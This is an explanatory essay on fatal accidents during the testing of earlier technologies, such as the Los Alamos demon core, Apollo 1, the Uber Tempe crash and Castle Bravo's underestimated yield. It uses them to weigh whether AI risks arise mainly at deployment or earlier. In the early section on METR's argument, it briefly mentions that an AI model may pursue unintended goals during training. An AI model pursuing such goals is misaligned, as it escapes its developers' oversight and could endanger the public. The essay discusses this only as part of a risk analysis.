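# Catastrophic accidents during the testing and development of earlier technologies

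## What a test-phase accident is and why the timing matters

A test-phase accident happens while engineers or scientists are designing, building or testing a technology, before it reaches ordinary users. Experiments with a plutonium core killed two physicists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in 1945 and 1946. A fire killed three astronauts in 1967 during a ground rehearsal, weeks before their planned launch. In London in 2006, the first six people to receive a new antibody drug fell gravely ill within hours.

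Test-phase accidents bear on whether a technology's serious failures happen only once it is in routine use. The gradual-failure view is that they mostly do. On this view, serious failures first appear as small ones in use, and people correct them before the stakes grow. For AI, the clearest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They argue that the risks of AI arise mainly from deployment, when people put a system to work, and much less from development. They also argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical decisions before anyone trusted it with consequential ones.

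Three months earlier METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had argued nearly the opposite. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* grants that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger the consumer, such as cars and toys, but argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public even if the company only possesses it or uses it internally. Thieves may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue unintended goals, possibly while still in training. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strict security long before anyone puts the results to use.

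The timing matters because safety checks often happen at release. If failures come with use and start small, checking then is sensible, and the first mishaps in the field will show what needs fixing. If some of the worst failures come earlier, a check at release is too late to prevent them. The risk before release is easy to overlook, as with clinical trials. METR lists them among the tests that protect consumers, which they do, but a trial is also the first time a new drug can hurt a person.

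### The terms

The test phase is the period when people design, build, try out and measure a technology before it enters routine use. Routine use, or "the field", means operation by ordinary users for the technology's intended purpose. A first test is the first trial of a new design, or of a known design under new conditions. For example, a drug that dozens of people have taken safely has another first test when someone takes a larger dose than anyone has before.

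An insider works on the test or has agreed to take part in it, and an outsider has done neither. Volunteers in a drug trial are insiders, however little they could know of the risk, and a fisherman downwind of a bomb test is an outsider. Some people fit less neatly. An Army guard was in the building when the Los Alamos experiment of August 1945 went wrong. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) notes that he was on duty but was not helping with the experiment, and puts his radiation dose at about 50 rem, roughly a tenth of the dose that killed the experimenter. He is an outsider under this definition, although his job, unlike the fisherman's, required him to be near the test.

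It is also not always clear what counts as an accident. In July 1954, operators in Idaho deliberately drove a small reactor, BORAX-I, into a power surge that they expected to melt about 4 percent of its fuel plates. The surge released 135 megajoules instead of the predicted 80 and blew the reactor apart. McLaughlin and colleagues call this an accident only in the sense that it was larger than expected. That sense is worth keeping because a test that goes badly wrong can teach a good deal about the quality of forecasts even if it hurts no one.

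### Cases on the line

Chernobyl is the most famous accident on the boundary between testing and routine use. Unit 4 of the Soviet power station had been in service since December 1983 when it exploded on 26 April 1986, while staff were carrying out a test. They were checking whether a turbine, spinning down after its steam supply had stopped, could briefly power the plant's pumps in an emergency. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes the findings of a Soviet commission, which concluded that this test belonged among the trials that precede operation. The unit had gone into service without it.

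The commission also thought it wrong to treat the test as purely electrical, since it interfered with the reactor's protection systems. On the day, testing and routine use conflicted. The controller of the Kiev power grid asked the station to postpone the test, and the reactor kept running at about half power into the night. The accident can be classed under either routine use or testing, because the plant was already in routine use but its staff were carrying out part of a test phase that its builders had left unfinished.

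Sea trials raise a similar difficulty. The American nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank with everyone aboard during a deep dive on 10 April 1963. It had entered service in August 1961 and taken part in a naval exercise that September, so it was hardly a prototype. But the U.S. Naval Institute describes the dive as a sea-trials test after nine months of repairs and modification, and *USS Thresher (SSN-593)*, from the Naval History and Heritage Command, reports that 17 of the 129 dead were civilian technicians. According to a U.S. Navy account, all the Navy's ships return to a shipyard after their shakedown, the early period of operation that checks their systems. That makes the dive look like the last stage of the ship's testing, though it could also be called ordinary upkeep of a warship already in service. Calling it testing seems slightly more accurate, because the dive served to try out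 a modified ship.

The driverless car is an awkward case for a different reason. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the report on the crash by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The title describes the driving system as developmental, so the crash falls in the test phase. But it was not a first test, since Uber's test cars had already travelled that route about 50,000 times. The test also took place on a public street, where neither the woman nor other road users had agreed to take part.

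Her death can support either side of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor describe Uber's self-driving unit as notoriously lax about safety, and they point out that the company had to sell it. On one reading, her death was an early and limited failure, and the industry corrected itself before millions of such cars were on the road. It can also be read as a case of a technology killing an outsider before it had ordinary users. Narayanan and Kapoor add that Tesla's critics often accuse it of using its customers as beta testers (people who try out an unfinished product), which would further blur the distinction between testing and ordinary use.

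The definition of the test phase is based on time period, so Tempe falls inside it, Chernobyl falls outside it, and Thresher is close to the boundary. Other definitions would be defensible. Anyone who counts deaths from development should state how they classified these cases, because a single one can make up most of the total.

### Criticality and prompt criticality

To understand several of the nuclear accidents, readers need to distinguish between two easily confused states of a chain reaction.

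When a nucleus of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, written *k*, is the average number of new fission neutrons that each neutron produces during its life in the material. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself, a state called criticality. If *k* is above 1, the reaction grows. Every power reactor runs at criticality, so the state is not dangerous in itself. The danger depends on how fast the reaction grows once *k* passes 1, which depends on the time between one generation of neutrons and the next.

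Most neutrons emerge at the instant of fission. These are the prompt neutrons. The fragments of the split nucleus release a few more, the delayed neutrons, seconds to minutes later. For uranium-235 the delayed share is about 0.65 percent. A lecture example from West Texas A&M University shows what would happen on prompt neutrons alone. If *N₀* is the number of neutrons at the start and *τ* the time between generations, the number after a time *t* is

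*N(t) = N₀ e^((k − 1)t/τ)*

With *τ* at a thousandth of a second and *k* at 1.01, the reaction grows 22,000-fold in one second.

Delayed neutrons slow this down. They are few, but they arrive so late that they lengthen the average time between generations in such a reactor from 0.001 to about 0.085 seconds. If *k* exceeds 1 by a tenth of a percent, the power would grow 2.7-fold every second without delayed neutrons. With them, it grows by little more than 1 percent a second, which leaves time for an operator or a motor-driven control rod to act.

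That protection lasts only as long as the reaction needs delayed neutrons to keep going. The reaction reaches prompt criticality when the prompt neutrons can sustain it by themselves, and beyond that point it grows too fast for a person or a machine to stop. If *β* is the delayed share of neutrons, the threshold is *k*(1 − *β*) = 1, which for uranium-235 means a *k* of about 1.0065. Plutonium gives off a smaller share of delayed neutrons, so its margin is about a third as wide.

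Nuclear engineers call the gap between criticality and prompt criticality a dollar. An IAEA training text gives the example of a system 1.71 dollars above criticality, with a neutron lifetime of 60 millionths of a second. On prompt neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would multiply more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500 million times in a tenth of a second.

A dollar can correspond to a very small physical change. McLaughlin and colleagues describe a 1956 experiment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in which it equalled about one millimetre of liquid depth in a shallow tank of uranium solution 76 centimetres across. The operators triggered an emergency shutdown, which dropped a neutron-absorbing metal sheet into the tank. The reviewers think the burst occurred because the falling sheet made waves that briefly heaped the liquid into a shape well past prompt criticality.

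The heat from such a burst usually ends it. The material expands, bubbles form in the liquid, or the assembly flies apart, and *k* drops. By then, anyone standing beside the assembly has already received the first pulse of radiation.

### The main cases

The main accidents with earlier technologies, in order of date, are these.

| Date | What was under test | Deaths | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
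| August 1945, May 1946 | Plutonium "demon core", assembled by hand at Los Alamos | 1 in each | The experimenters; a guard in 1945 and seven others in the room in 1946 also received significant doses |
| December 1952 | NRX research reactor, Canada, during experiments with reduced cooling | 0 | Nobody seriously |
| March 1954 | Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb design, Bikini Atoll | 1, cause disputed | Outsiders: Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing crew; also American personnel |
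| July 1954 | BORAX-I reactor, Idaho, in a deliberate power surge | 0 | Nobody |
| November 1955 | EBR-I experimental reactor, Idaho | 0 | Nobody |
| October 1960 | Prototype Soviet R-16 missile, on its launch pad (the Nedelin disaster) | Dozens; counts differ | Insiders: launch staff and officials |
| January 1961 | SL-1 prototype power reactor, Idaho, during maintenance | 3 | Insiders: its crew |
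| March 1961 | Soviet pressure-chamber trial for spaceflight | 1 | Insider: the trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko |
| January 1967 | Apollo 1 spacecraft, in a launch rehearsal | 3 | Insiders: its astronauts |
| March 2006 | TGN1412, an antibody drug, London | 0 | Insiders: six volunteers |
| January 2016 | BIA 10-2474, a drug that acts on the nervous system, Rennes | 1 | Insiders: trial volunteers |
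| March 2018 | Uber's automated driving system, Tempe | 1 | Outsider: a pedestrian |

These are the severe and famous cases, so they cannot show how often tests go wrong or how often a failed test kills someone. McLaughlin and colleagues give a more complete list for one field, describing 38 accidents with reactors and critical experiments (deliberate approaches to criticality) between 1945 and 1997. Eight of these accidents killed a total of twelve people.

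Even in that list, the classification is debatable. The reviewers class SL-1 as a working reactor because it had run for about two years, although it was a prototype. They place a 1958 radiation burst at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium works, among fuel-processing accidents, although it happened in an experiment vessel. It killed three people, and counting it among the 38 accidents would raise their death toll by a quarter. The loss of Thresher alone, if the dive counts as a test, killed more than ten times as many people as all 38 accidents together.

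Narayanan and Kapoor would object to some of the rows for another reason. They leave military AI out of their argument and hold that accidents with civilian AI should be compared to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. That would remove the demon core, Castle Bravo and the Soviet missile. The remaining fatal cases are SL-1, the Soviet pressure chamber, Apollo 1, the Rennes trial and Tempe. All of them happened before routine use, and none killed more than three people.

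## Why first tests carry unusual risk

People run a first test because they do not know exactly what will happen. The forecast they use to judge its safety therefore rests on theory that nobody has checked under those conditions. For example, the power surge in BORAX-I was far stronger than the engineers had predicted.

First tests can also lack safeguards. Some do not exist yet, because designers often learn what protection a machine needs by watching it fail. Testers remove others on purpose, because a safety system that activates early can spoil a measurement. Operators reduced the normal protection for both the NRX experiments in Canada and the turbine test at Chernobyl.

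Testers also deliberately approach limits that ordinary users avoid. A submarine on patrol can stay well above its maximum depth, but a crew on sea trials, like Thresher's, has to go deep to find out whether the hull and pipes hold. Drug researchers raise the dose to learn how much people can tolerate, and doctors who later prescribe the drug stay below that level. Testing near a limit can break even a well-understood machine with every safeguard in place.

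### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Untested theory is the hardest of these causes to allow for, because the people judging the danger are using the same theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to account for it. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they point out, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

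*P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)*

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose engineers calculate a 1 in a million risk of disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under 1 in a million to the overall risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 times 1/100, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the engineers' figure.

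Most of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the calculation hardly helps. Even if the engineers reduced their own figure to zero, the total would still be 10 in a million, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would reduce it to about 6. For the same reason, extremely small calculated probabilities are not very informative. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in Oxford in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. At ordinary probabilities, allowing for mistakes makes little difference, and might change 10 percent to 10.001 percent.

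The chance that a safety calculation is flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also cite hospital studies that imply dose errors in about 1 to 2 percent of cases. These are rough comparisons, since biology papers and drug charts are not much like safety calculations for a reactor, but they make an error rate of one in a million hard to believe.

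A calculation can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

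When the estimated risk is one in a million, nearly any error that matters means the true risk is higher, because there is almost no room for it to be lower. With an estimate of 50 percent, a mistake could just as well have made the estimate too high as too low.

The weakest part of the method is that nobody knows how to estimate the risk if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, operated for five years under a safety report with a gap in its reasoning. The report counted the Earth's survival as evidence that natural collisions of the same kind are harmless, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom repaired the argument, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year, which is lower than the limit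 of two in a billion from an influential analysis behind the original report.

A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the example above, the second term would drop from 10 in a million to 1 in 100 million. But that independence is difficult to get before a first test, because both arguments will probably draw on the same unchecked theory.

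### What a track record adds

Experience is the usual remedy for doubtful theory. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how far a run of successes should reassure someone who knows nothing else. If a trial has succeeded *s* times in *n* attempts, the probability that the next one succeeds is

*(s + 1)/(n + 2)*

The rule of succession assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of that chance were equally likely at the start. This is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure before starting to count. Under the rule, the chance that the next attempt fails is 1 in 2 before any attempts, and 1 in 12 after ten successes in ten attempts. Reducing it to one in a million by counting alone would take almost a million successes in a row.

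Nobody runs a real test knowing nothing, so the figure of 1 in 2 is not a serious forecast for one. Laplace applied the rule to whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and added that anyone who understands why it rises should be far more confident. But a first test has no record, so all the confidence has to come from theory and from experience with similar things.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, uses failure probabilities close to those from Laplace's rule. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) gives a rocket that has flown twice without failing a 28 percent chance of failing on its third flight, compared with 25 percent under Laplace's rule. After ten flights without a failure, the FAA's figure is 7 percent and Laplace's is 8 percent.

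Laplace's rule assumes that the rocket stays the same and only the observer's knowledge improves. Real rockets also get better because engineers find and correct defects, a process called reliability growth. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which predicts the success of US national security launches from a record of more than 800 missions, found that reliability growth is one of the most significant influences on whether a launch succeeds.

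Estimates of how often early flights fail depend a good deal on which flights are counted. The FAA's 2005 guide separates developers who had never had a successful launch from experienced ones. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) covers only experienced developers but includes modified rockets, such as those with a new upper stage. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft circular from August 2025, covers new vehicles by new operators. The Space Review counted each rocket family's first orbital attempt, going back to Sputnik. Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* covers a whole year of launches of every kind, for comparison.

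| Flights counted | Source | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| New rockets, developers with no earlier success, 1980–2002 | FAA guide | 8 of 11 |
| New rockets, experienced developers, 1980–2002 | FAA guide | 5 of 18 |
| First two flights, new or modified rockets, experienced developers, 1980–2017 | Cross and Vesely | 15 of 151 |
| First two flights, new rockets, new operators | FAA draft circular | 19 of 67 |
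| First flight of each rocket family, to 2006 | The Space Review | 21 of 48, and 2 partial |
| All orbital launches, 2024 | Slingshot Aerospace | 8 of 259 |

Even the lowest early failure rate here, about 10 percent, is three times the rate for all launches in 2024. That may have been a good year. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) put the usual rate above 5 percent and found little improvement over fifty years. The oldest flights probably exaggerate the danger to a modern rocket because, as a later article in The Space Review objected, essentially nobody knew how to build a successful launcher at the dawn of the space age. But Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) found that half of all brand-new rockets since 1990 had been lost on their first flight, though results were better after 2000.

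Cross and Vesely also modelled how the risk falls for one hypothetical rocket, from 13.4 percent on the first flight to 7 percent after one success and 1.3 percent after ten. Some of the fall in real records may occur because companies tend to abandon rockets that keep failing, leaving the better designs to make the later flights.

Official forecasts miss early failures because standard risk assessments typically model a mature vehicle, from which testing and early flights have already removed many of the faults. They leave out or understate design errors, poor quality control and installation mistakes, which are most common at the start. A forecast for a first flight is therefore likely to underestimate the risk.

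Reliability growth is good evidence for part of the gradual-failure view, since failures come early and engineers correct them. But the failures do not start small. The first failure of a new rocket is often the loss of the whole vehicle.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Rocket builders can usually try again after losing their first rocket. In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb had to consider a failure from which nobody could recover. At a meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release more heat and set off more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

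According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, thought an atomic bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily nuclei in the air fuse, so the physicists could not rule it out. J. Robert Oppenheimer consulted Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's work in Chicago, and they concluded that they needed further experiments. The first bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945 without those measurements.

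Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret report the following year. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would produce energy with the rate at which the hot gas would lose it as X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. As long as it stays above 1, the reaction dies out. To be cautious, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse very readily, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

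The physicists were less certain than that result suggests. As the historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his blog, Restricted Data, they ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. Teller had already told Enrico Fermi, in an October 1945 letter, that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions about the first test rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller overstated the earlier doubt to make the hydrogen bomb look safe, but Teller's point about extrapolation is still a good description of why a first test is different.

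The conclusion was correct. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the reaction and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979, two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a fusion reaction. Igniting the oceans would take both twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

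Bethe thought the public had made far too much of the fear that a nuclear weapon could set the planet on fire. He called the idea "absolute nonsense" in an interview with John Horgan, published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the widely repeated figure of a three-in-a-million chance to an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, and Bethe denied that any such probability had ever existed. He had reason to be confident, because he had checked Teller's first calculation himself and, as Nautilus reports, found unjustified assumptions in it. The first argument was therefore flawed, but its errors overstated the danger.

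Toby Ord, one of the three researchers behind the formula, contrasts this success with a failure in his book *The Precipice*. According to the comments on Bayesian Investor's review of the book, *The Precipice* (2020), the same group also judged that lithium-7 would not take part in a thermonuclear explosion, and the Castle Bravo test proved them wrong.

Two forecasts, one right and one wrong, are hardly enough to establish how often such forecasts fail. For a rocket with one failure in two flights, the FAA's 2005 guide puts the limits on the chance of another failure at 11 and 89 percent. The two calculations also differed in kind. The ignition argument allowed for ignorance by assuming the worst about the reaction it studied, whereas the bomb designers had left a reaction out, which more caution about the others could not have corrected. The ignition report also left out a reaction, in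 which neutrons from the bombs turned atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the air. That reaction could not ignite anything, but physicists had not set out to show that it was harmless.

### Failures that testing cannot find

John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological failure, argues that more testing beforehand cannot always solve the problem of missing reactions. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), he describes epistemic accidents, which happen because engineers held a false belief for good reasons. He rejects the common assumption that every failure reveals an error somebody could have foreseen.

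His main case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight in 1988. The aircraft's designers had expected a crack in its skin to turn when it met a reinforcing strip and open a small flap, letting the air out safely. Instead, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up.

Every test simplifies real operating conditions. Engineers have to choose which loads, temperatures and kinds of damage to reproduce, and they use theory to decide which of these matter. If the theory leaves something out, the test probably will too, and the machine will pass. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer extends the argument to reactors and other technologies whose failure would be catastrophic. He thinks even the most rigorous assessment of them can contain undetectable errors. Airliners are very reliable, and he attributes this largely to manufacturers changing their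 designs slowly and airlines flying similar aircraft for decades and learning from each crash, but nobody has that kind of knowledge before a first test.

Epistemic accidents only partly explain the risk of first tests. The Aloha aircraft had been in service for 19 years, so these accidents can also happen to old machines, and some may appear only with age. Many test failures also have more ordinary causes. Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed past launch vehicle failures for NASA and found that the main root causes were faulty human interactions rather than unreliable components. Many of these faults are foreseeable, but a careless developer has a strong incentive to call the resulting accident unforeseeable. It is unclear how common true epistemic accidents are, but because they can happen, repeating the same kind of test will not eliminate the chance of a flawed argument.

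### When a failed test becomes a catastrophe

None of this shows that first tests are especially likely to kill people. The FAA's 2005 guide defines risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its consequences, and testers can greatly reduce the consequences. Because they know the test may fail, they can start at low power or with a small dose, and clear people from the area. The BORAX-I reactor blew apart without hurting anybody. An uncrewed rocket with an even chance of exploding poses little danger if it flies over empty sea. Some companies accept early failures as a way to learn. According to the FAA's draft circular, rockets developed under this "fail fast" approach generally fail more often on their initial flights than those whose developers try to fix weaknesses first.

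This seems right for most tests, and a well-run test may be safer than routine use by people who have stopped expecting trouble. But that safety depends on precautions that work even when the forecast is wrong, and testers often base the precautions on the same forecast. If they clear an area just large enough for the explosion they expect, underestimating the explosion also leaves people within its reach. In the formula, the risk of disaster given a flawed argument is then much higher than if someone had set the boundary without relying on that argument.

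Starting small has a similar weakness. It works when harm grows roughly in step with the size of the test, so that testers who overshoot modestly do modest damage and know to stop. Near prompt criticality, however, a tiny change can put a nuclear reaction beyond control. The warning can also come too late, because some harm is complete before anyone can react or appears only after the testers have exposed more people.

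Testers also cannot clear the area when people have to take part in the test. Astronauts have to rehearse inside the spacecraft, and researchers can only test a drug's effects on humans by giving it to people. A failure in such a test can injure the participants almost immediately.

The worst case is harm that spreads by itself. If nitrogen could have burned as Teller feared, a smaller bomb would have been just as dangerous if it was hot enough to ignite the nitrogen, and evacuation would not have protected anyone. The physicists could rely only on the argument that the nitrogen could not ignite.

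## Castle Bravo: a wrong forecast of a bomb's yield

At 6:45 a.m. on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, on the reef of Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Within hours, radioactive ash was falling on a Japanese fishing boat and on inhabited islands more than a hundred miles away.

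The usual account of Castle Bravo is broadly right that the designers overlooked a nuclear reaction, which made the bomb far more powerful than forecast. It attributes the fallout that reached people whom everyone had thought safe to this extra power. But the planners of the test also made a separate mistake about how fallout behaves, which might have been enough to contaminate the islands even at the forecast yield.

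### The extra tritium

The first American hydrogen device, Mike, had yielded 10.4 megatons in 1952, but it weighed 80,000 pounds and used liquid deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as fuel, which needed refrigeration. Bravo was an experimental device for developing a bomb that an aircraft could carry. It weighed 23,500 pounds and used a solid fuel, lithium deuteride.

In such a bomb, an atomic explosion makes the fuel hot enough to fuse. Deuterium fuses most readily with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. The fuel contains no tritium at the start, but neutrons produce it from the lithium during the explosion. Lithium has two natural forms, and both can supply it:

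*lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium + 4.8 MeV*

*lithium-7 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron − 2.5 MeV*

An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy suited to single nuclei. The designers counted on the lithium-6 reaction, which releases energy. But lithium-6 makes up only 7.5 percent of natural lithium, and the first American plant for enriching it had started up only the year before, so Bravo's lithium was at most 40 percent lithium-6. The designers treated the rest, lithium-7, as nearly inert.

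The lithium-7 reaction absorbs energy, so a slow neutron cannot cause it. But the fusion of deuterium and tritium releases neutrons with about 14 MeV, far more than the reaction needs. Each time one of them broke up a lithium-7 nucleus, the reaction produced a tritium nucleus, whose fusion releases 17.6 MeV, and left a neutron that could react again. Many of the neutrons then split uranium in the casing around the fuel. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) attributes 10 of the 15 megatons to fission. By omitting the lithium-7 reaction, the forecast therefore missed both the extra fusion and the extra fission it drove, and fission produces most of the radioactive debris.

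The designers may not have simply forgotten about lithium-7. Los Alamos was already planning to test a bomb with natural lithium, which is almost all lithium-7, so Wellerstein thinks somebody must have estimated how it would burn. According to a history of the British hydrogen bomb quoted by a reader of his blog, Los Alamos noticed the error and sent a warning that arrived too late, but the reader had found no other source for this.

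### How far off the forecasts were

Published figures for the best guess of Bravo's yield differ slightly. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) puts it at 5 to 6 megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory puts it at 6 to 7. Bravo was the first of six tests in Operation Castle, and Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Castle* gives the forecasts for all six. The yields below are in megatons.

| Test | Forecast in January 1954 (range) | Forecast after Bravo (range) | Measured | Error in first forecast |
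|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo, 1 March | 6 (4–8) | – | 15 | +150% |
| Romeo, 27 March | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 | +175% |
| Koon, 7 April | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 | −89% |
| Union, 26 April | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 | +73% to +130% |
| Yankee, 5 May | none; a late replacement | 9.5 (7.5–15) | 13.5 | +42% on the later forecast |
| Nectar, 14 May | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 | −6% |

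Five of these bombs had a forecast from before Bravo, and only Nectar's yield fell within the stated range. Lithium-7 explains why Romeo, which used natural lithium, exceeded its forecast. Union's lithium was 95 percent lithium-6, but it still yielded about twice its forecast. Lithium-7 cannot explain much of that error, so something else in the calculations was probably wrong too. Koon, the first hydrogen bomb from the new laboratory at Livermore, yielded less than forecast because its fusion fuel hardly burned.

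After Bravo, the forecasters raised their estimates and greatly widened their ranges, and the yields of four of the five remaining tests fell within the new ranges. These ranges probably reflected the forecasters' knowledge accurately, but a range of 1 to 18 megatons is too wide to be of much use in deciding where to put the ships.

Some people at Los Alamos had allowed for an explosion much larger than 6 megatons. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history by a Los Alamos scientist and an official of the US military's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that on 18 February 1954 the designers telegraphed the test's scientific leaders an upper limit for safety planning that was high enough to include 15 megatons. The narrower range in the table may have covered the yields the designers thought likely, while the telegram's limit allowed for yields they thought barely possible.

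### Why the planners expected the islands to stay clean

Before the Mike test in 1952, the planners were very cautious about fallout. They moved everyone off the test atoll and kept the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, aboard a ship for three days. According to Wellerstein, Mike produced a great deal of contamination, much like Bravo's, but it blew out over open sea, and the monitors seem to have been only on islands. Surveys accounted for only about 5 percent of the debris, and many planners concluded that the rest was trapped in the stratosphere, the calm layer of air that begins about 60,000 feet above the tropics.

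Mike's fallout had landed where nobody was measuring, so the test reassured the planners, although on the gradual-failure view such an event should have served as a warning. With budgets tight, they decided to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders during Castle.

The forecasters assumed that Bravo's dangerous fallout would come from a column of debris 15 miles wide, reaching to the base of the stratosphere. Debris from any higher, falling at the usual rate of 5,000 feet an hour, would take more than 12 hours to come down, and by then it would have spread out and lost much of its radioactivity.

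The forecasters added safety margins. They counted fallout for 12 hours, although experience suggested 6. They included finer particles than earlier studies had, which doubled the danger area, and widened its sides by 15 degrees instead of 10. None of these margins corrected the wrong assumption. The explosion pulverised about 10 million tons of coral and carried much of it into the stratosphere. The grains that reached Rongelap, an inhabited atoll to the east, were up to half a millimetre across and fell quickly from a cloud about 100 miles wide.

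In July 1953, Harold Plank, who directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported possible fallout from the top of the cloud. The planners agreed that nobody had proved the trapping theory, but they assumed that any debris from that height would fall slowly, so they treated the question as having no practical importance.

### The decision to fire and the slow evacuation

By the midnight briefing before the test, low-altitude winds had become light and variable. *The Bravo Accident*, which draws on the work of the historian Barton Hacker, reports that the task force running the test downgraded the outlook to unfavourable and sent its ships 50 miles further out. As a worst case, the forecasters assumed a 10-knot wind at 10,000 feet, which would push debris towards Rongelap and Rongerik, a neighbouring atoll with an American weather station. They calculated that the debris would take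 12 to 15 hours to arrive. Major General Percy Clarkson, the task force commander, and Alvin Graves, its scientific director, went ahead with the test.

The winds had been somewhat better on 27 and 28 February, when the bomb was ready. But Clarkson's orders forbade a test before 1 March.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 06:45 | Bravo explodes |
| About 07:45 | Fallout reaches Navy ships 30 miles from Bikini and traps the firing crew in their bunker |
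| About 08:15 | Ash begins to fall on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat some 80 miles to the east |
| 10:00–11:30 | People on Rongelap notice a fine powder |
| 13:18 | A monitor on Rongerik detects fallout |
| 14:50 | The monitor's pen goes off the scale |
| About 16:00 | The news reaches the command ship |
| 2 March, 11:30 | Evacuation of Rongerik begins |
| 13:40 | A survey aircraft confirms dangerous radiation at Rongelap, and Clarkson orders an evacuation |
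| 3 March, sunrise to 11:30 | The people of Rongelap leave |
| 18:00 | A destroyer leaves Ailinginae, a nearby atoll, with a fishing party from Rongelap |
| 4 March, 10:50–12:45 | The people of Utirik, further east, leave |

Radiation outside the firing crew's bunker reached about 40 rem an hour. (The records use roentgens and rads, which are close to the rem for this radiation.) The crew waited in the bunker's most heavily shielded room for 11 hours. On the ships, sailors went below while salt water washed the decks, and several later developed mild skin burns.

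The islanders had no such shelter. On Rongelap, the schoolteacher Billiet Edmond watched the powder turn the leaves white, and children played in it. Nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout. Jabwe, the local health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns on his own initiative. There was a drought, and people were already living on half a litre of water a day.

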